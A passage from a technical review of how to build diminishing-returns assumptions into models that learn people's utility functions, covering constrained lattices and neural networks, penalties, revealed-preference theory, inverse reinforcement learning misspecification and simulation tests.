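$$(1-z_2)(\theta_3-\theta_1)+z_2(\theta_4-\theta_2)$$

A monotone table has $\theta_3\ge\theta_1$ and $\theta_4\ge\theta_2$, so the slope is never negative. The utility is then a constant plus a non-negative multiple of the area curve, and stretching or shrinking a concave curve vertically leaves it concave. If the table fell as the area score rose, the multiple would be negative, which would flip the curve upside down and make it convex.

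Suppose the four values are 0, 1, 2 and 5. The slope is 2 in the darkest flats and 4 in the brightest, so extra space adds twice as much utility in the brightest flats. Returns to floor area diminish in both. As with the guests and wine, returns can still accelerate when both inputs rise together.

A lattice model has a separate curve for each input, so the curves can have different shapes. The model can be concave in floor area and convex in commuting time, where each extra minute matters less than the last. As long as the table rises with the score, a curve can also rise and then fall, the way people's liking for a room does as it gets warmer. Narayan and Zhao add constraints on pairs of inputs, which can require, for example, that an average rating count for more when there is more reason to trust the raters.

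The main difficulty is the size of the table. A table with two values per input has 1,024 entries for 10 inputs and more than a million for 20. Gupta and colleagues therefore use many small tables, each covering a few randomly chosen inputs, and add up their outputs. A sum of concave functions is concave, so adding the outputs preserves the shape. When there are still too many inequalities to correct after every step, the training procedure checks a random sample of them. The argument above also depends on the interpolation formula being linear in each score. A faster alternative lacks this property and needs further constraints on the table.

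### Neural networks with restricted weights

A neural network has no heights that a designer can constrain directly, because its shape depends on the weights in every layer. Amos, Xu and Kolter found a suitable restriction on the weights in *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016). Park and Kim (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions*, write each layer of such a network as

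$$z_{k+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_kz_k+U_kx+b_k),\qquad W_k\ge 0$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $z_k$ is the output of layer $k$ and $z_0=0$. The weights $W_k$, which connect one layer to the next, must not be negative, and neither must the weights that combine the last layer into the final output. The weights $U_k$, which connect the inputs directly to each layer, can have either sign.

The proof that the network is convex goes layer by layer. Each unit in the first layer applies ReLU to a straight-line function, which gives a convex function. Each later layer adds convex functions with non-negative weights, which gives another convex function, and then applies ReLU, which preserves convexity because it is convex and never decreases. A single negative weight can make the network non-convex. For example, ReLU($x$) − ReLU($x$ − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its slope first increases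 and then decreases.

For concavity, Gupta and colleagues replace ReLU with −ReLU(−$x$), which leaves negative numbers unchanged and turns positive ones into zero. This function is concave and never decreases. To make the network's output increase with particular inputs as well, the designer must also forbid negative weights on the direct connections from those inputs. *Polyconvex anisotropic hyperelasticity via group symmetrization* (2026), which uses such networks to model elastic materials, gives the corresponding rules for convex activations: non-negative weights after the first layer make a network convex, and non-negative weights in every layer make it both convex and monotone.

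These rules cause trouble for a designer who wants only a monotone network. The simplest way to ensure that more floor area never lowers utility is to use ReLU and forbid negative weights everywhere. But this also makes the network convex, so each extra square metre must add at least as much as the last, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The chain rule shows why. If one layer computes $g(x)$ and the next applies $h$ to the result, then

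$$f''=h''(g)\,(g')^2+h'(g)\,g''$$

and when $g$ and $h$ are both increasing and convex, no term on the right can be negative.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, remove this side effect by alternating ReLU with −ReLU(−$x$) from layer to layer. The network can then curve upward or downward, while its output never decreases as an input rises. They prove that three hidden layers are enough to match any increasing function at any finite set of points. Earlier monotone networks avoided forced convexity with bounded activations, which level off at both ends, so those networks cannot continue a trend beyond the data.

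The network of Gupta and colleagues also cannot be constrained to be concave in one input and convex in another. A model of people's preferences for flats may need to be concave in floor area and convex in commuting time. But both inputs pass through the same units, whose activation makes the network either concave or convex in every input with a curvature constraint. Reversing the sign of commuting time, so that higher is better, does not help because the mirror image of a convex curve is also convex.

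*Saddle Networks* (Warin, 2026) gets around this by multiplying the outputs of separate networks. One term might be $p(x)\,q(y)$, where $p$ is convex, $q$ is concave and neither is ever negative. Multiplying a function by a non-negative number preserves its shape, so the product is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, and so is a sum of such products. Warin proves that this design can approximate any continuous function that is convex in one input and concave in another, provided the function meets an extra condition on how the two inputs interact. The proof does not extend to several inputs of each kind. On all nine test functions with one input of each kind, the design had a lower error than COMONet, an earlier network that also combines shapes but allows only simple interactions between the convex and concave inputs. These tests used exact mathematical functions, so they show what the networks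 can represent, not how well they learn from noisy human choices.

Chen and colleagues build a network with one branch for the constrained inputs, another for the rest, and a final part that combines them without breaking the constraint. The constrained branch takes the highest of several straight lines, which gives a convex function. To get a concave function, they fit the negative of the target and reverse the sign of the result. In simulations with 40 inputs and 1,000 observations, imposing concavity on more of the inputs generally made their estimates of an average effect more precise and added little bias. They did not tune the settings separately for each number of constraints. They note that much work remains on networks for other shapes that economists assume, including constraints on several inputs jointly.

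Park and Kim also provide networks that obey weaker shape constraints. One of these, with its sign reversed, can rise to a peak and fall again without being concave, so it could represent the bell-shaped curve for comfort at different room temperatures, which a concave network cannot. They also calculate how many straight or flat pieces are needed to approximate a convex function. For smooth functions of $d$ inputs, the smallest error that $m$ pieces can guarantee shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/d}$, counting errors in slope as well as in value. Halving the error takes four times as many pieces with two inputs but 1,024 times as many with ten, so convexity alone does not make functions of many inputs easy to approximate.

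### Penalties, priors and pretraining

A penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. The designer keeps an ordinary model and trains it to minimise

$$\text{prediction error}+\rho\times\text{average of }\big[\max(0,-f'(x))+\max(0,f''(x))\big]$$

over a set of check points. The first term in the brackets is positive where the curve falls, and the second where it steepens. The number $\rho$ sets how much violations matter relative to prediction errors, and the designer has to tune it.

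Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, explain why penalties often leave some violations. The penalty falls to zero once the curve has the right shape, so the curve can drift back into violation as training continues to fit the data. They instead train a second network whose output is always positive, and penalise any gap between this output and the slope of the main network. Some gap nearly always remains, so this penalty keeps pushing the slope towards valid values after the violations have gone.

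They compared the methods by fitting an increasing function to 100 noisy observations, repeating the training 100 times. The penalty method avoided violations in only 2 runs, while the second-network method and a network with built-in monotonicity avoided them in all 100. However, the penalised network sloped the wrong way at only 0.6% of the points checked, typically by a tiny amount, compared with 24% for an unconstrained network. Such small violations would hardly matter in predicting which of two flats a renter will choose, but in pricing financial options, the paper's main application, even a slight violation can imply a risk-free profit that should not exist.

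Penalties become less reliable as inputs are added, because the points where they are checked cover the space more thinly. When Wiedemann and colleagues fitted convex functions of four or five inputs, every run with the penalty or the second network had violations. A network with built-in convexity had none, but it fitted the data less closely at every number of inputs tested. Sartor and colleagues note that designers usually check penalties only at the training examples, which leaves the shape uncontrolled elsewhere.

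Another soft method is to start with a Bayesian prior over the possible curves and update it with data. For example, if utility is $x^b$, returns diminish when $b$ is between 0 and 1 and accelerate when it is above 1. A designer might expect $b$ to be about 0.5, give or take 0.1, while a few observed choices suggest 1.1, give or take 0.3. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, weighting each figure by one over the square of its uncertainty gives a combined estimate of 0.56. With a hundred times as many choices, the data's uncertainty might shrink to 0.03, and the combined estimate would be 1.05. Enough data can therefore override the designer's expectation, whereas a shape constraint would keep $b$ at 1 or below however much data there was. A prior that gives no probability to values above 1 has the same effect as the constraint.

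Designers can also put the assumption into the training data. They take a theory with diminishing returns, use it to generate many artificial choices, and train a neural network to reproduce them. They then continue training on a smaller set of real choices. The network starts with the theory's curve but can learn a different one from the real choices. Researchers have used this approach for choices between gambles.

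### Adjusting a trained model

Sometimes the designer cannot retrain a model and can only see its predictions. The designer can reshape the predicted curve afterwards, but Chen and colleagues warn that this becomes impractical with many inputs. In *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024) instead put a band around each prediction and widen it until a curve with the required shape nearly fits inside.

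Suppose predictions should fall as an input rises. The procedure takes an example from a separate calibration set, changes only that input, and compares the bands around the two predictions. The pair fails if the band at the higher input lies entirely above the band at the lower input, because no falling curve could then pass through both. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate, and the procedure finds the narrowest band that meets it, with a small allowance for the size of the calibration set. This guarantees that the average failure rate on new cases will not exceed the chosen rate, as long as those cases come from the same source as the calibration data.

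In one test, the model predicted a power plant's output, which should fall as the vacuum at the turbine's exhaust rises. To compare accuracy, Overman and colleagues turned each band back into a single prediction:

| Model | Mean squared error | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.19 | 75% |
| Adjusted, 10% allowed | 10.47 | 10% |
| Adjusted, 5% allowed | 11.42 | 5% |
| Adjusted, 1% allowed | 14.46 | 1% |
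| Retrained with the constraint | 16.21 | 0% |

Most of the improvement in shape came with little loss of accuracy, but the last few percentage points came with a much larger loss. The failure rates apply to the bands, though, so the single predictions may still have the wrong shape.

Adjusting a model sometimes increased its error more than retraining did. For data on abalone, a kind of shellfish, retraining with the constraint raised the error only from 5.41 to 5.45, while the strictest adjustment raised it to 6.67. For data on the strength of concrete, retraining lowered the error from 24.15 to 22.44. But the retrained models had an advantage, because they could also be trained on the calibration data.

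Overman and colleagues also report a test of concavity, in which the model predicted demand for shared bicycles from the temperature. The failure rate fell from 54% to 2%, while the average error rose from 94 to 122. But the published procedure reverses the inequality, so it fails a curve whose middle lies above the straight line between two outer points, as a concave curve's should. Unless their code differs from the published procedure, the failure rates measure departures from convexity and provide no evidence about diminishing returns.

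Larger models may still need such corrections. In a simulation by the same researchers, the true output rose with an input, but some training labels contained a systematic error. A network with 5 hidden units learned a rising curve. One with 5,000 also learned the error, and its curve did not rise throughout.

| Method | Guarantee | Flexibility | Tuning needed | Outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
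| Fixed formula | Diminishing returns at every valid input | Very low | Almost none | Follows the formula |
| Curve of straight pieces | Diminishing returns above the lowest position | Any diminishing curve, but no interactions between inputs | Number of positions | Flat in the version of Gupta and colleagues |
| Lattice model | The same, for one input at a time | High; allows interactions and a mix of shapes | Number of positions, number of tables and inputs per table | Flat |
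| Shape-constrained neural network | Diminishing returns everywhere, jointly in the constrained inputs | High, but usually either concave or convex | Ordinary network settings, to which results can be sensitive | Keeps the shape; with ReLU-type units, ends in a straight line |
| Penalty | None, though violations are often small | Works with almost any model | Strength of the penalty and choice of check points | No control beyond the check points |
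| Prior | None, unless it rules out other shapes | Data can override it | Strength of the prior | Relies heavily on the prior |
| Pretraining on a theory | None | That of an ordinary network | Amount of artificial data and of later training | Depends on the network |
| Conformal adjustment | A maximum average failure rate for the band | Works with any trained model | Acceptable failure rate | No guarantee |

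## What mathematical results say the assumption can add

How much a diminishing-returns constraint adds depends on what the data already show about the shape of a person's utility function. Some kinds of choices show nothing about it, so all the curvature in the learned function comes from the designer's assumptions. Other kinds can determine the curve if there are enough of them, so with those a correct constraint helps mainly while data are scarce.

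### What choices reveal about curvature

Suppose a man always takes the larger of two sums of money. Both $\sqrt{x}$, which has diminishing returns, and $x^2$, which has accelerating returns, fit his choices, because both give a larger number to a larger sum. Error-free choices between sure amounts show only how he ranks the amounts. A designer could rule out $x^2$ by requiring concavity, but no number of such choices could show whether the designer was right.

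Choices between gambles can distinguish a concave utility function from a convex one. A person with utility $\sqrt{x}$ would take 40 dollars for certain over an even chance of 0 or 100 dollars, since $\sqrt{40}$ is about 6.3 and the gamble's average utility is 5. Someone with utility $x^2$ would gamble, since the average is then 5,000, compared with 1,600 for the certain 40 dollars. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions acts as if maximising average utility. Those preferences determine the utility function up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, and neither change can turn a concave curve into a convex one.

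When the man has chosen between only a few gambles, many utility curves fit his choices, and assuming concavity narrows the range. Give 0 dollars a utility of 0 and 100 dollars a utility of 1, and suppose he is indifferent between a certain 40 dollars and an even chance of 0 or 100, so 40 dollars has a utility of 0.5. If the designer assumes only that more money is never worse, the utility of 70 dollars could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Concavity narrows this to between 0.75 and 0.875, because the curve at 70 cannot lie below the straight line joining its points at 40 and 100, or above the line from 0 through 40, extended upwards. A model can then predict his choices in many gambles that nobody has offered him. If his utility is not concave, those predictions may be wrong, even though they are just as precise.

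Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions also imply that people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *Random Rank-Dependent Expected Utility*, study a rival theory in which an outcome's weight also depends on how it ranks among the others. They note that such weighting can make people averse to risk even when their utility is a straight line. For example, a woman with straight-line utility who gives the better half of an even gamble a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.5 values an even chance of 0 or 100 dollars at 35 dollars. Someone who weighs probabilities correctly and has the utility $x^{0.66}$ gives it the same value. The two would value an even chance of 50 or 100 dollars differently, at 67.50 dollars with the weighting and about 73.50 with the curve. A learner that assumes correct weighting will mistake her pessimism for diminishing returns, and a concavity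 constraint will not prevent this.

Real choices also contain errors. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people are consistent in only about 75% to 85% of risky choices. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these errors are informative because the closer two options are to being chosen equally often, the smaller the implied difference in their utility. Noisy choices between sure amounts can therefore reveal the curvature of the utility function, which error-free ones cannot. But inferring curvature this way requires assuming a distribution of errors.

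Under the formula, the renter's made-up choice probabilities, 0.73 for 60 square metres over 50 and 0.57 for 100 over 90, correspond to utility differences of 1.0 and 0.3. The probabilities would be the same if every ten square metres added 1.0 and the renter's errors were about 3.3 times as large when both flats are large. These choices therefore cannot distinguish shrinking returns from growing errors. The constraint does not rule out growing errors either, because it allows utility to rise in a straight line with size.

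### Why purchases cannot refute concavity

A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference between them. But Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that no finite number of such purchases, even at many different prices, can test whether returns diminish.

His theorem, which *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) sets out in full, concerns a list of baskets $x_t$ bought at prices $p_t$. Suppose some utility function fits the list, meaning that each basket was the best she could afford. Suppose also that near any basket there is another she would like better. Then a strictly increasing, continuous and concave utility function also fits the list. The condition about nearby baskets is needed because indifference between all baskets fits any purchases.

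To construct the concave function, one looks for a utility $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each purchase, such that every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$ satisfies

$$u_s\le u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra dollar at the time of purchase $t$, and $p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$ is how much more basket $s$ would have cost than basket $t$. Such numbers exist unless the purchases contradict one another, for example because she bought A when B was cheaper and B when A was cheaper. The utility of any basket $x$ is then

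$$U(x)=\min_t\{\,u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)\,\}$$

This is the lowest of several straight-line functions, so it is concave, like the floor-area curve that was the lowest of three lines. According to *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019), assuming concave utility is therefore consistent with exactly the same sets of purchases as the assumption about nearby baskets, which seems much weaker. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) adds that the constructed utilities are only ordinal, since any increasing transformation of them fits the purchases equally well.

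A constraint that the data cannot refute can still be false. A knitter who likes big projects in one colour might value $r$ balls of red wool and $b$ balls of blue at $r^2+b^2$, so that her returns to each colour accelerate. With 10 dollars to spend, she buys 10 red balls when red costs 1 dollar and blue 1.10, and 10 blue balls when the prices are reversed. The utility function $r+b$ fits both purchases, because it also favours the cheaper colour.

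Now a friend offers her either 8 red balls or 5 of each colour. She prefers the 8 red, which are worth 64 to her against 50 for the mixture, but $r+b$ ranks the mixture higher, by 10 to 8. So does every increasing, concave function that fits her purchases. She bought 10 blue balls when 8 red would have cost only 8.80, so the function must rank 10 blue above 8 red. It also ranks 10 red above 8 red because it is increasing. The mixture lies halfway between 10 red and 10 blue, so a concave function gives it at least their average utility, which is more than the utility of 8 red. Assuming concavity therefore doesn't worsen predictions of what she buys at fixed prices per ball, but it produces a wrong prediction for this new kind of choice.

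Purchases made under package offers or quantity discounts can show that a concave utility function is the wrong assumption. Afriat's theorem applies only when each good has a fixed price per unit. Otherwise, a list of purchases can contradict every concave utility function. The theorem also requires a finite list, because some infinite lists fit a utility function but no concave one.

In 1991 the economist Rosa Matzkin showed how to estimate an increasing, concave utility function from choices that contain errors. According to Chen and Liu, her method first finds the utilities of the observed options that make the choices most probable, considering only utilities that an increasing, concave function could produce. It then interpolates between them. With several inputs, the condition on the utilities has the same form as Afriat's inequality, but the method must estimate the slopes instead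 of deriving them from prices. The designer has to supply a formula for the errors but not for the utility function, and later methods need neither.

Chen and Liu apply the same idea to gambles. They set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1, require the curve between them to be increasing and concave, and limit how steep it can be. Their method estimates the curve and the typical size of people's errors together. They prove that the estimate approaches the true curve as choices accumulate, under certain conditions on the gambles. The proof covers only people who maximise average utility, have concave utility functions and make errors of the assumed kind.

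### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about people's preferences without assuming how their mistakes arise. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. The observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. So without assumptions about the planner, an observer who knew exactly how a person would behave in every situation still could not rule out any reward function.

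An obvious reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and is perfectly irrational.

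Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to the description, while a sensible one has to add much more, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing the sign of a sensible reward function, and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, also explains the same behaviour just as simply.

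In their poker example, Alice stays in a hand against Bob. She may want to win money and believe, from the cards on the table, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action. Watching Alice play other games would normally reveal her aim, but only to an observer who already assumes a good deal about how people think.

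Parts of the argument are informal. It requires a "reasonable" programming language, because a sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived one, and the claim that sensible explanations are complex is a conjecture. Still, the argument supports Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that a learner needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which it cannot get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and infer that humans must share some of them, since people often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

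Diminishing returns seems to be a candidate. It restricts what people can want, and ordinary purchases cannot establish it. But it excludes few of the absurd explanations. Consider a model that must give renters increasing, concave utility for floor area:

- If the renter wants nothing, utility is a flat line. A flat line never falls or gets steeper, so it satisfies the constraint unless the designer requires utility to rise strictly.
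- If the renter wants to do exactly what they do, the same flat is worth 1 when the renter takes it and 0 when the renter passes it over for a larger one. No function of floor area can do this, so the choice of input excludes this explanation, whatever the curvature.
- If the renter wants small flats and always chooses badly, utility falls with floor area. The requirement that utility increase excludes this. Concavity alone does not, because a falling straight line is concave.

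Assuming diminishing returns does not by itself rule out any of the three, and every increasing, concave function remains possible if the planner can be anything. The assumption also does not determine how quickly returns diminish or which choices are mistakes. For example, an assumption about floor area cannot establish whether a renter who seems to overrate fresh paint is making a mistake or really values it.

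The Bradley–Terry formula removes far more of the ambiguity because it specifies the planner, but a learner using it interprets every systematic mistake as a preference.

### How quickly a constrained estimate improves

Suppose the designer accepts some such link and now has $n$ numerical ratings, each equal to the true utility plus random noise. Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, review what happens when a learner considers every curve of the required shape and chooses the one with the smallest squared distance from the ratings. With one input, the average squared error at the rated points shrinks at least in proportion to

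$$n^{-2/3}\ \text{for monotone curves,}\qquad n^{-4/5}\ \text{for convex or concave curves}$$

With ten times as many ratings, the guaranteed error is therefore about 4.6 times smaller under monotonicity and 6.3 times smaller under concavity. Requiring the concave curve to increase as well does not improve the exponent. The error of a correct formula with a fixed number of unknowns falls faster, in proportion to $1/n$.

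The standard alternative is a smooth estimator, which might average the ratings near each point. With well-chosen settings, its error also shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$ if the true curve has a bounded slope, and to $n^{-4/5}$ if its second derivative is bounded. These rates match those under the shape constraint, so the constraint's advantage is not a faster rate. Either assumption, shape or smoothness, rules out curves that wiggle wildly and is enough to achieve these rates.

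What the constraint saves is tuning. Someone who averages nearby ratings has to decide how wide an interval to average over. A narrow interval leaves too much noise in the curve, a wide one flattens real bends, and the best width depends on the unknown curve. The least-squares methods in Guntuboyina and Sen's review have no such setting. For monotone curves, the error bound is

$$C\left(\frac{\sigma^2V}{n}\right)^{2/3}+C\,\frac{\sigma^2\log(en)}{n}$$

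where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $V$ is the total rise of the curve and $C$ is a constant. Over a wide range of $V$, no method can beat this by more than a constant factor, even one that is told $V$ in advance.

These methods also do better, without any adjustment, when the true curve is simple. If the curve consists of a few flat steps, or is concave and made of a few straight pieces, the error falls almost as fast as $1/n$. That is nearly as good as knowing in advance where the steps or pieces begin.

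A designer with plenty of data can tune a smooth estimator on ratings held back from training, so this advantage matters most when data are scarce. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó likewise expect shape constraints to help mainly with small samples. When the unconstrained estimate already has the right shape, imposing that shape does not change the estimate. The rates also measure error only at the rated points, so they give no guarantee for flats larger than any in the data.

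Learning slows down as the number of inputs grows. The table shows how many times more data the best possible method needs to halve its average squared error on the hardest functions of each type, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Number of inputs | Monotone in every input | Jointly concave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

Joint concavity looks much more useful than monotonicity here, but smooth estimators achieve the rates in the last column without assuming concavity, as long as second derivatives are bounded. Fitting a concave function by least squares does not even achieve those rates when there are five or more inputs.

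An additive model avoids most of the slowdown by learning a separate curve for each input. More inputs then add to the error but leave the exponent unchanged. Guntuboyina and Sen note that learning a single curve for a weighted sum of the inputs also avoids the difficulty. In both cases the improvement comes from restricting how inputs combine, whatever the shape of the curves. However, an additive model cannot represent complements such as guests and wine.

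### What a false assumption costs

Thresholds, such as the price of a train ticket, show the cost of a false constraint. Suppose the third unit of some good completes a fare, so most of the value comes with that unit. A learner that requires concavity, and has precise ratings of all five amounts, gets the following result:

| Units | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
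| Best concave fit | −0.8 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 8.0 |

The best fit is the straight line $-0.8+2.2x$. It rises by 2.2 at every step, although the step from 2 units to 3 is worth 5 and each of the others is worth 1. A model that only required utility to increase would match all five values exactly.

The line has an average squared error of 0.96, the lowest any concave function can reach, so more ratings of these amounts cannot bring a concave estimate below that. Without the constraint, the expected error keeps falling as ratings are added. If single ratings have a noise variance of 9, averaging ten at each amount brings it to 0.9, and from then on the unconstrained estimate is better.

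Choices between sure amounts would not reveal the problem, because the line ranks all five amounts correctly, but choices involving gambles would. An even chance of 0 or 4 units has an average utility of 4 for this person, who therefore prefers it to a certain 2 units, which has a utility of 2. The model gives both options a utility of 3.6, so it predicts that the person is indifferent. No other concave function could correct this, because concavity requires the utility of 2 units to be at least the average of the utilities of 0 and 4. A designer could see from such choices that the assumption is false, but a model that keeps the constraint could not learn from them.

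The error can be worse when the data are choices. Suppose a person compares neighbouring amounts, equally often for each pair, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. They choose the larger amount 99% of the time between 2 and 3 units, and 73% of the time in the other three comparisons. In the best concave fit, the first three steps are worth about 1.5 each and the last is worth 1.0. This gives two units a utility of 3.0 and the gamble 2.8, so the model recommends the two units even though the person prefers the gamble.

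### When the model of behaviour is wrong

A learner can also make the right assumption about utility but the wrong one about behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse learners that infer a reward function from how someone acts over time. Such learners often assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the better an action's long-term consequences, the more likely the person is to take it. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to sequences of actions.

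The results depend on how accurate the learned reward must be. If the reward only has to lead to the same best course of action, the Boltzmann assumption works for anyone whose most likely action in each situation is the best one. If the reward has to rank all courses of action correctly, the assumption can be wrong only about how noisy the person's behaviour is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a learner that assumes perfect behaviour cannot handle any departure from it.

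Skalse and Abate also prove that even a tiny mistake about how much a person discounts the future can produce a very wrong reward function. Such a mistake can distort the curvature of the learned utility, and a diminishing-returns constraint can correct this only when the error is towards accelerating returns. For example, a man with linear utility values money a year from now at 90% of money today, so he is indifferent between 90 dollars now and 100 in a year. If a learner assumes the figure is 95% and that his utility is $x^b$, it has to satisfy $90^b=0.95\times100^b$, which gives $b\approx0.49$, almost a square root. The constraint allows this result, even though the man's returns don't diminish. If the learner assumes 80% instead, it finds $b\approx2.1$, and the constraint reduces this to the correct value of 1.

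Skalse and Abate also show that a slight inaccuracy in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference, because someone who barely prefers A to B behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers B to A. This applies to every model in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour. However, their measure of error gives the same weight to reversing a faint preference as to reversing a strong one.

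They also consider learners that know the true reward function belongs to a restricted set, which could be the set of functions with diminishing returns. This restriction can leave fewer reward functions that fit the behaviour. It does little to protect against a wrong model of behaviour, unless it happens to remove the mistake's effect on the data. Both benefits require the true reward function to be in the set.

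These are mostly worst-case results, and they assume unlimited data. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) with less discouraging results. Wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

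## Tests on simulated people whose preferences are known

With simulated people, researchers can directly measure how well a learner recovers a utility function. They write down a function, have a computer make choices with it, give the learner only the choices, and compare the learned function with the original. *Recovering utility* (2023) likens recovery to statistical consistency, in which an estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate.

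### A person who answers almost at random

Chen and Liu simulated someone choosing between gambles with prizes of up to 100,000 dollars. The utility of $y$ dollars was

$$u(y)=\frac{1-e^{-6y/100{,}000}}{1-e^{-6}}$$

which rises from 0 to 1 with strongly diminishing returns. The first 10,000 dollars add 0.45 and the last 10,000 about 0.002. The learner had to estimate the curve at 50 amounts from between 400 and 5,000 choices.

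Chen and Liu tested four versions of the learner. The first assumed that utility was increasing, concave and no steeper than a set limit. The second dropped the slope limit, the third also dropped concavity, and the fourth made none of these assumptions. Averaged over 30 runs, every version got closer to the truth as choices accumulated. Each added assumption sped this up except the slope limit, which they had set too loosely to matter. As published, the limit allows 10 units of utility per dollar, so the whole curve could rise from 0 to 1 within ten cents.

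This looks like good evidence for concavity, but the simulated person's answers were extraordinarily noisy. With an error scale $\sigma$, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/\sigma}}$$

and $\sigma$ was 10. No two options can differ in utility by more than 1, so the person picks a certain 100,000 dollars over nothing with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or about 52.5%. It would take some 1,600 direct choices between the two before the preference for the money stood two standard errors clear of chance.

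According to the figure Chen and Liu cite, real people give the same answer 75% to 85% of the time when asked the same question again. The simulated person does so only 50.1% of the time, even on the easiest possible question. A real person who repeats an answer 75% of the time must be choosing the favoured option about 85% of the time. If the two options differ in utility by 0.3, for example, that requires an error scale of about 0.17. The simulation's error scale is nearly sixty times larger. Measured by Fisher information, 5,000 of the simulated answers then provide about as much information on a utility difference as three answers from the more realistic person.

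The experiment covers only cases with extremely little information, where a correct constraint should help most. The ranking of the four versions may well be the same for real people, but the size of the advantage cannot be.

Chen and Liu's measure of error is also hard to interpret. They divide each utility by the noise scale before comparing the learned values with the true ones, so the measure combines mistakes about the curve with mistakes about the noise. A version can therefore score better by estimating the noise more accurately, without learning anything new about how returns diminish. After division, the true values lie between 0 and 0.1, so setting every value to zero would give a largest error of 0.1. In a separate test with the same noise and 200 amounts on the curve, the largest error was still 0.154 after 1,000 choices, even with the better of two sets of questions.

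The same problem undermines another of their results. When they fixed the error scale at 1 or 100 instead of estimating it, more data hardly reduced the error. But a learner with the scale fixed at 1 always gives the top prize a scaled utility of 1, while the true value is 0.1, so its largest error is at least 0.9 even if it learns the shape of the curve exactly.

The 200-amount test shows that the choice of questions matters. Chen and Liu compared sets of gambles varied enough to determine every point on the curve with sets that left some combinations of points undetermined, using the same assumptions about shape for both. The overall error was 2.34 after 600 choices from the varied sets and 2.57 after 1,000 choices from the others, so the varied sets needed at least 400 fewer choices to reach the same error.

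### A person who never makes a mistake

Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, simulated a person who answers without error. Their learner keeps track of every utility curve that fits the answers so far. Each new question splits the remaining curves into two groups, and the answer eliminates one group. Once the answers have narrowed the possibilities enough, the learner adds a point to the curve, halfway across the widest gap between existing points, and starts a new round.

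The true utility was again exponential, $(1-e^{-6x})/(1-e^{-24})$ for amounts from 0 to 4. Wei and colleagues ran the method with and without a concavity constraint. Both versions assumed that utility never falls and used the exact slope of the true curve at its steepest point, so the comparison shows what concavity adds to a good deal of other correct information.

The table gives the error at the end of the first three rounds, starting from the amounts 0, 0.6, 2 and 4. The error is the area between the true curve and the most distant curve that still fits the answers. The whole graph has an area of 4.

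| Round | Without concavity | With concavity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.384 after 4 questions | 0.505 after 2 questions |
| 2 | 0.259 after 7 questions | 0.226 after 8 questions |
| 3 | 0.170 after 15 questions | 0.162 after 12 questions |

By the third round, assuming concavity had saved about three questions out of fifteen. The advantage then faded because the answers themselves ruled out the curves that weren't concave. After the first round, even the worst remaining curve in the unconstrained version was concave.

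Between the 12th question and the 64th, the error of the constrained version fell only from 0.162 to 0.148, because the learner had no point between 0 and 0.6, where the true curve completes 97% of its rise. It drew a straight line across that interval, and the area between that line and the true curve is 0.146, nearly all of the remaining error. When the next round added a point at 0.3, the error dropped to 0.078. A straight line satisfies a concavity constraint, so the learner had to ask about an amount between two known points to find out how sharply the curve bends there.

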